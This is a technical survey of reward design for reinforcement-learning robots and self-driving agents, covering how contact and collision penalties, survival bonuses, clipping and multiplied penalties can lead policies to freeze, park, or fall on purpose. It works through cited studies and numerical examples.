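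They didn't test Huang and colleagues' method, which, unlike the one they tested, favours gentle contact. But they criticise it for treating the hand as a whole and ignoring where each finger touches. Counting contacts also has a weakness, because the bonus shrinks for a contact that the task requires repeatedly.

### Penalising only unwanted contact

Later projects have run into the same avoidance. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a robot to pick up tofu. Adding only a penalty for stress in the tofu made the policy so cautious that it didn't touch the tofu. The full method also uses demonstrations and a curriculum that makes the task harder in stages, and it reduced the stress while keeping a high success rate. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations squeezed the least water out of the tofu,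 but picked it up less than half as often as the full method did.

A penalty for approaching part of an object can make a robot avoid the whole object. In *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025), the reward penalises a robot hand for approaching regions it shouldn't grasp. The hand avoided the object altogether when the penalty was too strong, and often strayed into those regions when it was too weak.

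A contact penalty can help when the robot can do the whole task without the penalised contact. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) trained a hand to turn objects in the air, and penalised contact with the table so that the hand wouldn't use the table for support. Success in the air was 87 per cent with the penalty and 4.1 per cent without it. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty encouraged a robot to play only with its fingertips. The robot learned faster at first with the penalty, but its final accuracy was the same.

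Obstacles need a more carefully designed penalty, because a robot may earn more reward by pushing them aside. *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot to use a foot as a hand, penalises both contact and its force. The robot could keep a penalty on force alone small by pushing an obstacle very gently, and a penalty on contact alone small by giving it one short, hard shove. These penalties are added in a second stage of training, after the robot has learned to move its foot to a target.

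### Leaving room for gentle contact

A force limit lets the robot touch things without a penalty. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained a robot arm to assemble parts and penalised only the force above a limit $F_{\text{th}}$:

$$-\beta \max(0,\; \|F\| - F_{\text{th}})$$

The policy receives the limit as an input and trains with many values of it. On the real robot, it inserted a peg in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 64 or 71 per cent for versions trained without the penalty, depending on the controller's stiffness. When the robot had to thread a nut, the nut always slipped out of the gripper without the penalty. The penalty improved success as well as gentleness because excessive force was a cause of failure.

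A force limit that is too low still prevents success. For a buckle that needed 15 newtons to close, Noseworthy and colleagues started with a limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each attempt until the policy predicted that it had succeeded. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 newtons. The policy had mostly stayed within the lower limits, even though this meant failing. Unlike a penalty schedule, this procedure adjusts the force limit after training.

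Other projects leave a margin for similar reasons. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) penalizes unsafe force only when it is at least 10 newtons above the safety limit, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) sets a range of 5 to 50 newtons for a humanoid robot's contact with a person, so the force can be too low as well as too high.

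*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) directly penalises touching too lightly. When a command would press the arm into a surface, the reward subtracts 0.02 points for every newton above or below a target force, and another 0.02 for every newton above a limit set 1 newton higher than the target. With a limit of 10 newtons, an arm that touches nothing is 9 newtons short of the target and loses 0.18 points per step. An arm that presses at 12 newtons loses 0.10, and one that presses at 14 newtons loses 0.18, the same as the arm that touches nothing.

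This policy adjusts the arm's movements as the arm carries out another controller's commands. With a peg that fitted its hole to within 0.02 millimetres, the real robot succeeded in 36 to 58 per cent of trials, compared with at most 22 per cent for a conventional position controller. The average estimated contact force was less than half as large. But the comparison tests the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for too little force.

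Gentle contact can also earn a positive reward. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to take small objects from a person's palm. The safety term gives $50 - F$ points, times a weight, for touching the hand with a force of $F$ newtons, and 0 for not touching it. Reaching the object earns another 500 points. With a weight of 2, the total stays positive up to 300 newtons, so even a dangerously hard touch scores higher than staying away. The safety term still makes a gentle touch score higher than a hard one.

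Without a safety term, 52 per cent of simulated attempts exceeded 50 newtons, and giving that term a weight of 1 reduced the share to 13 per cent. The final version, with a weight of 2 and extra terms for smoothness and approach speed, exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2 per cent of attempts and succeeded in about 87 per cent. A weight of 2 without the extra terms produced overly cautious movements, so the weights still need tuning even when the learner is rewarded for contact. In 360 handovers with real people, forces stayed below 10 newtons, but a separate safety filter also limited the arm's speed in those trials.

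A force penalty is less risky when the reward function already encourages holding on to the object. In *TAC-LOCO* (2026), a four-legged robot with a gripper earns rewards for preventing slips and keeping its grip. Adding a penalty for excess force cut the average grasping force to 53 per cent of its previous level, with about the same success.

### When a collision ends the episode

Harsh treatment of contact can also produce the opposite failure, in which the robot collides every time. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it couldn't observe. The pillars always stood in nearly the same places, so the arm could learn roughly where they were. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm's collision rate rose to 100 per cent under a version of the reward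 with no penalty for coming close to a pillar.

Hao doesn't analyse the cause, but the reward used in the later experiments suggests one. At every step, the arm loses points equal to its distance from the goal in metres, plus 0.05. An arm that does nothing and stays 0.3 metres from the goal for all 100 steps therefore loses 35 points. If it crashes after five steps, it loses about 1.75 points plus a collision penalty of 0.2. Reaching the goal in ten steps would score roughly +3, including the 5-point success bonus. Crashing would then be a local optimum, worse than reaching the goal but far better than doing nothing.

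A larger collision penalty would not necessarily fix this. In the same example, a learner that can't yet get past the pillars would do best to crash if the penalty is below about 33 points, and to hover away from the pillars if it is above that. In either case, the easiest improvement doesn't lead to the goal.

A simpler explanation is also possible. The straight line from the start to every goal passes through at least one pillar, so an arm that heads directly for the goal hits a pillar. If the episode ends there, the arm never gets past the pillar or receives the bonus for reaching the goal. The penalty for coming close to a pillar helps under either explanation, because it steers the arm away before it collides.

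Hao then let episodes continue after a collision. The arm could pass through a pillar, losing 0.2 points for every step inside it. The version without the proximity cost reached the goal safely 92.5 per cent of the time, but passed within 10 millimetres of the pillars on average. When Hao raised the collision penalty to 10 points, the arm still reached the goal safely in 90.2 per cent of episodes, and the average gap grew to 17 millimetres.

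With the proximity cost, the gap was 48 millimetres. When Hao tested the arms on pillars of nearly twice the radius, the version with the proximity cost succeeded safely 89.4 per cent of the time. Without it, the rate was 9.5 per cent with the original collision penalty and 18 per cent with the 10-point penalty. Hao calls the proximity cost a potential field, but it is an ordinary penalty, not a difference of potentials. It can also be too strong. At double the weight, 3 of 10 runs never learned to reach the goal.

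*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) allows a mobile robot a limited number of collisions before the episode ends, a compromise between ending it at the first collision and never ending it for one. This lets the robot retry a difficult arrangement of obstacles. In simulation, robots trained this way needed less experience to reach a given success rate, and small allowances gave the most consistent gains.

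## Collision penalties in driving and navigation

A car can complete its route without hitting anything, whereas a robot hand has to touch things to do its job. A designer can therefore penalise every collision without ruling out any part of the driving task. But a parked car never speeds, runs a red light, leaves the road or drives into anyone, while a car that tries to drive commits many infractions early in training.

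If the reward contains only such penalties, parking is the best policy. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point this out in *CaRL* about a reward that Lu and colleagues had used, which penalised collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. Lu's car still learned to drive because the team also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because the other cars replayed recorded trips and so would crash into a car that stood in their way. Parking would have been optimal if the other cars had braked for a stationary car.

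### Points for a car that is not moving

Most driving reward functions reward progress, but many also give points for driving properly. In a common design, the car earns points for how closely its position, heading and speed each match those of an ideal car. A car parked straight in the middle of its lane gets full points for position and heading, and also for speed wherever the ideal speed is zero.

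Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt a reward of this type to reproduce an earlier learned driver called Think2Drive. With speeds in metres per second, its speed term is

$$1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{7.5}$$

The target is normally 80 per cent of the speed limit. It falls steadily to zero as the car approaches a red light or another vehicle. On a road with a limit of 30 kilometres an hour, a stationary car therefore gets:

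| Where the car stands | Target speed (m/s) | Points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 6.7 | 0.11 |
| 10 metres before a red light | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| Within 4 metres of a red light | 0 | 1.00 |
| Within 8 metres of the vehicle ahead | 0 | 1.00 |

As far as this term is concerned, stopping at a red light is worth as much as driving perfectly on an open road. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds of every minute. A car that never leaves it averages 0.85 points per step, out of a possible 1, and takes no risk. (The full reward also pays for distance travelled, which makes waiting less attractive.)

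Roach, a popular learned driver for the CARLA simulator, was trained with PPO on a reward with added terms for speed, position and heading. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained it, some agents learned to wait at green lights until the next red, because lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. One agent was doing this after about 2 million steps of experience.

In many runs the agent later stopped waiting, which suggests that waiting was only a local optimum. But one fully trained agent still showed traces of it, slowing from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and speeding up to 5 once it had passed. The team presumes that slowing down raised its chance of catching the next red.

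### A reward based on progress alone

For their own driver, CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues made progress along the route the only source of reward:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks this reward while the car breaks a minor rule:

| Violation | Factor |
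|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Driving away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being within a second of a predicted collision | 0.5 |
| Exceeding $n$ of six comfort limits, such as those on acceleration | $1 - 0.5 \times n/6$ |

Multiplying route progress by the penalties, a form that some walking rewards also use, removes the credit for standing still. A parked car completes 0 per cent of its route at each step, so its reward is zero however well it is positioned in its lane.

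Major infractions, such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode, so the car can't earn the rest of its 100 points. Collisions and running red lights also incur a terminal penalty, $T$, of 1 point.

In this formula, the factors for rules that a beginner can't help breaking have to stay above zero. A car that has just started to learn will brake and swerve uncomfortably on most trips, and in CARLA the comfort and predicted-collision factors stay in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, after a violation. If the comfort factor were zero, a single jolt would remove all reward for that time. With the published values, a car that exceeds all six comfort limits and is close to a collision still keeps a quarter of its reward.

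The terminal penalty has to be small, or the agent would lose points on average by starting to drive. The training routes are 1 kilometre long, and 1 point equals 10 metres of progress. With a terminal penalty of 1 point, the car breaks even if it crashes once every 10 metres, or once every 40 metres if it keeps only a quarter of its reward. A penalty of 50 would raise the break-even distance to at least 500 metres, far more than an agent can drive between crashes early in training.

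Even with a small terminal penalty, a good driver loses a lot by crashing. The simulator runs at ten steps a second and the discount factor is 0.99. At 16.4 kilometres an hour, CaRL's average speed after training, the discounted value of future driving is about 4.6 points. A crash forfeits those points and subtracts 1 more. A beginner that would have crashed a few metres later anyway loses almost nothing beyond the 1-point penalty. The total loss from a collision therefore grows as the driver improves, without a penalty schedule.

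### The effect of larger mini-batches

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, with hazards such as other cars running red lights. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. They also varied the mini-batch, the set of steps from which PPO calculates one adjustment to its network. Each score is an average over five training runs:

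| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 steps | Mini-batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The extra guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, but with large ones the Roach agent did not drive at all on many routes. Staying still kept its position and heading rewards high but lost it much of the speed reward. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

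The team hypothesizes that larger mini-batches smooth the updates and so make PPO more likely to get stuck in a local optimum. This is consistent with the one-action example, in which a single lucky batch could prevent a collapse. But the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from too little training. The team enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates, so the network got only a quarter as many updates for the same total experience. An agent that was just starting to accelerate may have needed more training, like the A1 that stood still before it walked.

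The evidence that the cars stayed parked comes from watching what the agents did, because a score of 2 isn't enough to show it. Roach's score also dropped from 22 to 2 when the team raised the learning rate in Roach's original settings and changed nothing else.

Larger mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. With some changes to the network and a wider view of the road, CaRL scored 31 after 10 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024, and 64 after 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a hand-written planner with inside information about the hazards scored 73. CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, so its gain did not come from reckless driving.

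All of these results come from simulation, with perfect information about surrounding traffic. Jaeger and colleagues also caution that their reward gives the learner little guidance. PPO adds up rewards over many steps, which may help it learn from such a reward. Algorithms that learn mainly from one step to the next may do less well with it, but the team did not test any.

### When added terms do no harm

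The same team found that adding terms worked better than multiplying them in nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic recordings, with scenes that last 15 seconds. nuPlan's official score adds up progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping clear of predicted collisions. For one version of CaRL, the team added these terms in the same proportions and doubled the training experience. The score rose from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car, and from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic that doesn't.

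A parked car gets the full score for speed and comfort under this reward, and usually for keeping clear of collisions. For that reason, the same reward led to worse driving in preliminary CARLA tests. Jaeger and colleagues give two reasons why nuPlan is different. It starts each car at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the agent can't avoid driving, and replayed traffic may run into a car that stops. The second reason is weakened by their nuPlan rules, which don't end the episode when something hits a stationary car. The moving start alone could be enough to explain the difference, since it gives the agent practice at driving before it has learned to stop.

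### What happens to a car after it crashes

In self-play, where the same policy controls many cars at once, a crash also affects the other cars' training. GPUDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, lets the designer choose what happens after a crash.

If the simulator ignores the crash, the car drives on, and the designer has to add a penalty to discourage collisions. In this set-up, early crashes can make the critic too pessimistic, and the training data fills with situations that a competent driver would never see. If the simulator removes the car, no penalty is needed, but at first most cars disappear within ten steps, so the simulator spends much of its time on restarts, and the agents rarely see what lies further along the road. If the simulator stops the car in place, the result is closest to a real accident, and the other cars have to learn to drive around the wreck.

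Self-play projects have chosen differently:

| Project | After a crash | Penalty for a crash at 10 m/s | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) | The car drives on | 0.75 | 1 for the goal |
| Sisask and colleagues (2026) | The car's run ends if its collision weight is at least 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 per waypoint |
| Rowe and colleagues (2026) | The car stops where it is | 1 to 4 | 1 for the goal |

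In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests on 10,000 new scenarios, 0.44 per cent of cars collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. Another 0.14 per cent did neither but still missed their goals, so at most about one car in 700 just stood still. These averages include cars that started right next to their goals. Without those cars, the share of goals reached in the training scenarios drops from 99.84 to 99.40 per cent.

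A car may also fail to reach its goal because it lacks a skill. When the team placed goals behind 27 cars, 42 per cent neither crashed nor arrived. The training data contained few such goals. After 15 minutes of extra training on these scenes, every car reached its goal.

### Random collision weights

The two 2026 projects give each car its own collision weight and feed that number to the policy as an input. A single network thus learns to drive both carefully and recklessly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars this way on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real vehicle. They draw the weight $C$ at random between 0 and 1, and a car that hits another at $v$ metres per second loses

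$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

Each car has up to eight waypoints to reach, about five seconds apart, worth 0.25 points each. At 10 metres per second, a crash with a penalty weight of 1 subtracts 2 points, as much as all eight waypoints are worth. With a weight of 0.1, it subtracts 0.2 points, less than one waypoint is worth. Early in training, cars with a high weight may do better to stay still, but those with a low weight still have a reason to drive, and the shared network can learn to steer from them. Sisask and colleagues randomise the weights to get a varied mix of drivers. They do not test whether this also helps the network learn to drive, but that benefit follows from the sizes of the rewards.

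The reward also gives a stationary car up to 0.0027 points a second for lane position and heading, even with the largest weights. A car that reaches a waypoint every five seconds gets 0.05 points a second, plus a small bonus for moving at 2.5 metres per second or faster.

The weights changed how the cars drove. In 49 per cent of collisions late in training, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1. Such pairs make up 19 per cent of all pairs if the weights are evenly spread. When one car had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one.

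Sisask and colleagues set all the reward weights to their maximum for testing. On recorded American traffic scenes, their better network collided in 2.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow, an earlier system that also used random weights and inspired both projects. In CARLA, the Tartu policy got blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, and both cars braked and stayed there. Sometimes it stopped halfway through a tight turn that it had room to complete. The researchers suspect that training on the Tartu map had not prepared it for such turns. Gigaflow was almost never blocked in the same tests, so random collision weights do not by themselves cause cars to get stuck.

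In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) draw the collision-penalty weight between 0 and 3 and add 0.1 points for each metre per second of impact speed. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts between 1 and 4 points. If a car that drives either reaches its goal and earns 1 point or crashes at that speed, driving scores higher on average than standing still when the car reaches its goal more than 50 per cent of the time at the lowest weight, and more than 80 per cent at the highest.

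The reward includes two small terms to keep cars moving. One rewards driving along the lane at more than 2.5 metres per second. The other is a time penalty meant to discourage stalling, but as printed it applies only while the car is moving or accelerating, so a parked car avoids it. This hardly matters, because at the settings used after training the speed reward is 100 times as large as the time penalty.

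The team then used the policy that learned from this reward to train a second one to drive from camera images, still with random weights for each car. They fixed the collision weight at its maximum only after training, to make the second policy drive carefully. On a test that rebuilds real streets, it had the best average score of the methods compared. But in the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, it completed 35 per cent of its routes on average, compared with 47 per cent for a similar network that had learned by imitating human drivers.

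Rowe and colleagues watched the drives and found that their self-play policy gave way to the hostile vehicles and often got stuck. The imitator tended to drive fast, which let it outrun them. But over the whole test, the imitator collided at an average speed of 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play policy. A policy that gets stuck when other vehicles are trying to hit it is behaving quite sensibly, but a score that counts only distance would not reflect this.

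### Timid and aggressive racing

In a race, a driver who avoids every risk of contact will lose. GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo, had to be fast without driving unfairly. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively in an internal test just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, in July 2021. The human testers said officials would throw such drivers out of the event.

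A larger collision penalty is the obvious remedy, but *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a short account of the project, reports that drivers become timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low. GT Sophy showed both faults in its first event, which Sony's team lost. It picked up penalties for reckless driving but also gave way unnecessarily. After retraining, it won a rematch that October.

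Sony AI notes that a racer can't eliminate the risk of collision, because an opponent may brake a fraction of a second earlier than expected. If every contact carries the same penalty, the agent is also penalised for collisions it could have prevented only by staying well back. One answer is to penalise the situations in which a referee would usually blame the driver, such as hitting another car from behind. The agent can then race closely as long as it doesn't cause a crash. The published accounts describe this trade-off without reporting the penalty at which the agents became timid.

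### Minimum speeds and time limits

A designer can penalise a car for being too slow instead of adjusting the collision penalty. In *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), Mertens, Ruof and colleagues trained a model of how drivers behave at junctions without traffic lights. They report that without a countermeasure, the policy would brake to a standstill to prevent collisions.

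The car gets a reward of 2 points at every step, minus penalties for harsh acceleration, speeding, following too closely, and collisions, which subtract 5,000 points. The reward includes nothing for making progress, so once a car has stopped, it keeps the full 2 points per step, the most any car can get. Without the countermeasure, standing still would be a global optimum, so the reward itself had to change.

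Mertens and colleagues added a minimum speed:

$$v_{\min} = \min\left(v_{\max},\ \sqrt{2 \times 1\ \text{m/s}^2 \times d}\right)$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit and $d$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead or, if the car has to give way, to the stop line when that is closer. The square root is the highest speed from which the car can still stop in that distance while braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared. Below the minimum, the car loses points in proportion to the shortfall, up to 20 a step. For a stationary car on a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, this gives:

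| Clear distance (metres) | Minimum speed (m/s) | Points per step, standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | −18.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | −12.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | +2.0 |

A car can now earn a net positive reward while standing still only if it is within about a metre of whatever it is waiting for. It loses no reward for slowing down smoothly as it approaches, but it would under a plain penalty for driving below the speed limit.

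The collision penalty still matters. On a clear road, driving properly earns 20 points a step more than standing still, so driving is better in the long run only if the car averages more than 250 steps between penalized collisions. This condition is far easier to meet than the earlier one, which was impossible for any driver.

A cruder method is to end the episode when the car has barely moved for a set time. CaRL's training does this if the car has not moved faster than 0.1 metres per second for 90 seconds, which is long enough to sit through a red light. The reconstructed Think2Drive uses 100 seconds. Such a limit caps the points from parking, but under CaRL's reward a parked car earns nothing anyway, so there the limit mainly saves simulator time. The limit also doesn't force a car to make progress, since a car that creeps forward once a minute never triggers it.

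### The freezing robot problem

Robots can also stop moving without having learned to. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which can occur when a robot plans a path through a crowd. The planner predicts where people will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

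The less certain a planner is about each person's path, the more space it has to keep clear, until the robot has no room to move and freezes. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists this growth in uncertainty as one cause of freezing. But Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty had little to do with the problem, and even perfect predictions of each person's path would not cure it, according to the 2018 paper. The planner lacks a model of cooperation. If two people walk towards a robot side by side in a corridor, a planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap. In reality, they would probably step aside a little as the robot moved over. In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore developed a prediction method that accounts for this cooperation.

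A planner that freezes in a crowd does so because of what it predicts at that moment, and it moves again when the crowd thins out. An agent that has learned to do nothing may stay still even in an empty room, so testing the robot with nobody around is a simple way to tell the two problems apart. They need different remedies, because lowering a collision penalty doesn't help a planner that rules out every unsafe path, and a better model of pedestrians may not help an agent that has learned never to move.

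The distinction is less clear for robots that learn to move through crowds. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) lists the rewards commonly used to train such robots. A collision subtracts 0.25 points, coming within 20 centimetres of a person subtracts a little, and most other steps earn nothing. A robot can therefore avoid every penalty by staying in a quiet corner. According to the paper, robots that don't reach the goal within 30 seconds usually fail because of the freezing robot problem. But a timeout alone doesn't show whether the robot stood still, circled or took a long detour.

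*HiCrowd* (2026) measures standing still as the percentage of time steps on which the robot's speed is zero. Testing in denser crowds than those used in training can also reveal freezing, because a robot may keep moving only at the densities it trained with. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) trains its robots among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre space and tests them with up to 21.

Learned crowd navigators don't always become too cautious. In *TASC* (2026), a service robot rarely ran out of time. When the crowd grew from five to ten pedestrians, its success rate fell from 93.4 to 78.8 per cent, mainly because collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5 to 17.4 per cent. In most of these collisions, a pedestrian who had seen the robot walked into it.

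The researchers then tried a rule that stopped the robot's forward motion whenever a collision was close. When the rule applied half a second before a predicted collision, it prevented only 6 to 15 per cent of collisions. When it applied two seconds before, in simulations with ten pedestrians, the collision rate rose to 30.9 per cent and the timeout rate to 14 per cent, because people walked into the stopped robot. These simulated pedestrians make little effort to avoid the robot, and real ones might avoid it more often. But a robot that stands still among people who don't give way can still be hit, so a collision penalty would give it a reason to keep moving.

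## Survival bonuses, clipping and multiplied penalties

A robot can keep its penalties low by standing still, or by falling over as soon as possible, since the fall ends the episode and the penalties stop.

Which of the two scores higher depends largely on the length of the episode. Suppose a standing robot loses $s$ points per step for the torque that holds it up. A beginner that tries to walk loses $m$ points per step and falls after $k$ steps, which ends the episode and subtracts a termination penalty $F$. In an episode of $T$ steps, falling scores higher than standing when

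$$mk + F < sT$$

With $s = 0.1$, $m = 0.5$ and $k = 20$, the failed attempt loses 10 points before the termination penalty:

| Episode length | Standing still | Falling, before the termination penalty | Termination penalty above which standing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | −5 | −10 | Standing always wins |
| 200 steps | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | −100 | −10 | 90 |
| 1,000 steps, discount factor 0.99 | −10.0 | −9.1 | 1.1 |

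Discounting makes a big difference because it removes most of a standing robot's later losses. Under the same reward, one robot can therefore learn to fall and another to freeze. As with Hao's simulated arm, a larger penalty for ending the episode would only replace one failure with the other. A clumsy walk that lasted all 1,000 steps would lose 500 points.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, ran into both outcomes with a simulated A1. Their reward per step was

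$$r = 3 - e^2 - w_e E$$

where $e$ is the speed error as a fraction of the desired speed, and $E$ is the power used, divided by the robot's weight and the desired speed. The 3 points are a survival bonus, which they included to stop the robot from ending episodes early. In their main system, the network chose only the timing of the steps and a conventional controller moved the legs. An energy weight $w_e$ of 0.37 worked well there.

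For comparison, they trained two networks that controlled the joints more directly. One adjusted a built-in cycle of leg movements. Early in training, the robot used so much energy that the reward was mostly negative, and the network learned to end each episode early. The team cut the energy weight to 0.037 to keep the reward positive. By the formula, a robot moving at exactly the desired speed now earned a positive reward as long as $E$ stayed below 81, up from 8.1. The robot slowly learned to walk, though only on three legs.

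The other network had no built-in movements to start from. Yang and colleagues gave it the lower energy weight and added penalties for tilting and for holding its body at the wrong height. It learned to stand for the whole episode. A good walk would have earned almost 3 points. A robot standing in a good posture loses 1 point for its speed error, which leaves nearly 2. A robot that walks at half the desired speed, 5 centimetres too low and tilted by 11 degrees, loses about 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.15 points, so standing scored higher than a clumsy walk.

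The training method was an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of a network and favours those with the highest returns over whole episodes. It had no critic, so a pessimistic critic can't explain either failure.

### What a survival bonus pays for

In the example above, a survival bonus of 0.1 points per step would raise the undiscounted return for standing to 0. Falling after 20 steps would still score −8 or less, so the robot would no longer gain by ending the episode.

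A robot that walks for the whole episode earns the same total bonus as one that stands still, so the bonus doesn't change which of the two scores higher. But a robot that falls loses the bonus for all the remaining steps, so a larger bonus favors standing still over walking unsteadily.

Two standard test tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo show how much this can matter. The Farama Foundation's documentation describes a four-legged robot in *Ant* and a two-legged one in *Humanoid*. Both tasks reward forward speed, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot's body leaves a permitted range of heights.

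| | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus per step | 1 | 5 |
| Reward per step for moving at 1 m/s | 1 | 1.25 |
| Largest possible effort penalty per step | 4 | 0.27 |
| Bonus for standing through the whole episode | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps a robot must walk at 1 m/s to match that, ignoring effort | 500 | 800 |

In Humanoid, the effort penalty hardly matters, but a robot that walks at 1 metre per second and falls before step 800 scores less than one that only keeps its balance. In Ant, the effort penalty is the bigger obstacle. Torques drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range incur an average penalty of 1.33 points per step, which exceeds the survival bonus of 1 point. An Ant that applies no torque and stays at a permitted height keeps the full bonus.

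The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that the robots learn faster since a correction to the survival bonus. Earlier versions also gave the bonus on steps when the robot was outside the permitted range. By default the episode ends then, so the correction should remove only one step's bonus per fall. The foundation recommends that people who load their own robots start with an effort weight of zero and raise it as needed, which amounts to running a penalty schedule by hand. Its example for ANYmal uses a weight of 0.001, compared with Ant's default of 0.5.

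In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. They averaged ten runs for each value and left the bonus out of the final scores to keep the comparison fair. The usual value of 1 did much better than the other two. Without a bonus, the robot fell forwards and had trouble finding a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

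They also cite two 2018 papers, by Henderson and colleagues and by Mania and colleagues, as evidence that a survival bonus can trap some algorithms in a local optimum. In their own tests, the problem was worse when the network set target positions for the joints, because target positions make standing easy. To avoid this, they started training from a wide range of poses and returned to the usual starting pose once the robot had a basic gait.

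### Clipping the total at zero

Another way to remove the incentive to fall is to replace every negative total reward with zero. LeggedGym-Ex is a training framework that keeps most of the conventions of legged_gym, an older and widely used code base for walking robots. At each step, it multiplies every reward term by its weight, adds the results and, if a setting called "only positive rewards" is on, replaces a negative total with zero, according to its *Developing Custom Reward Functions*. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* turns the setting on by default. This clipping does not apply to the termination penalty.

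With clipping, no further step can lower the return, so the robot gains nothing by falling early. In the example at the start of this section, standing and flailing would both score 0, and falling would score 0 minus the termination penalty.

Clipping can also prevent the collapse in the earlier one-action example, where only numbers above 3 earned a reward. Every failed attempt would score 0, so nothing would push the agent towards smaller numbers, while the rare successes would still push it towards larger ones. This is similar to skipping the batches without reward, as *Action Guidance* did.

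But clipping negative totals to zero stops the learner distinguishing between bad behaviour and worse. A robot whose total improves from −10 to −1 scores 0 both times, so its reward doesn't reflect the improvement. If almost every early step falls below zero, the robot has very little to learn from.

Clipping also weakens the penalty for occasional violent movements, even for a skilled robot, because each one loses only the reward for a single step. Suppose one gait earns 0.8 points on each of ten steps, while a rougher one earns 1 point on nine steps and −5 on the tenth. The smooth gait would win by 8 points to 4, but clipping raises the −5 to 0, so the rough gait wins by 9 to 8. If one violent movement could break a gear, the designer needs a penalty outside the clipped sum.

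### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, kept the reward positive without making all bad steps equal. They trained Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{pos}} \times \exp(0.2\, r_{\text{neg}})$$

where $r_{\text{pos}}$ is the sum of the positive terms and $r_{\text{neg}}$, a negative number, is the sum of the penalties. With no penalties the factor is 1, and it shrinks towards zero as they grow. Ji and colleagues chose this form to discourage the robot from ending the episode early. They still subtract 10 points, outside the formula, when any part other than the knees and feet touches the ground, which ends the episode.

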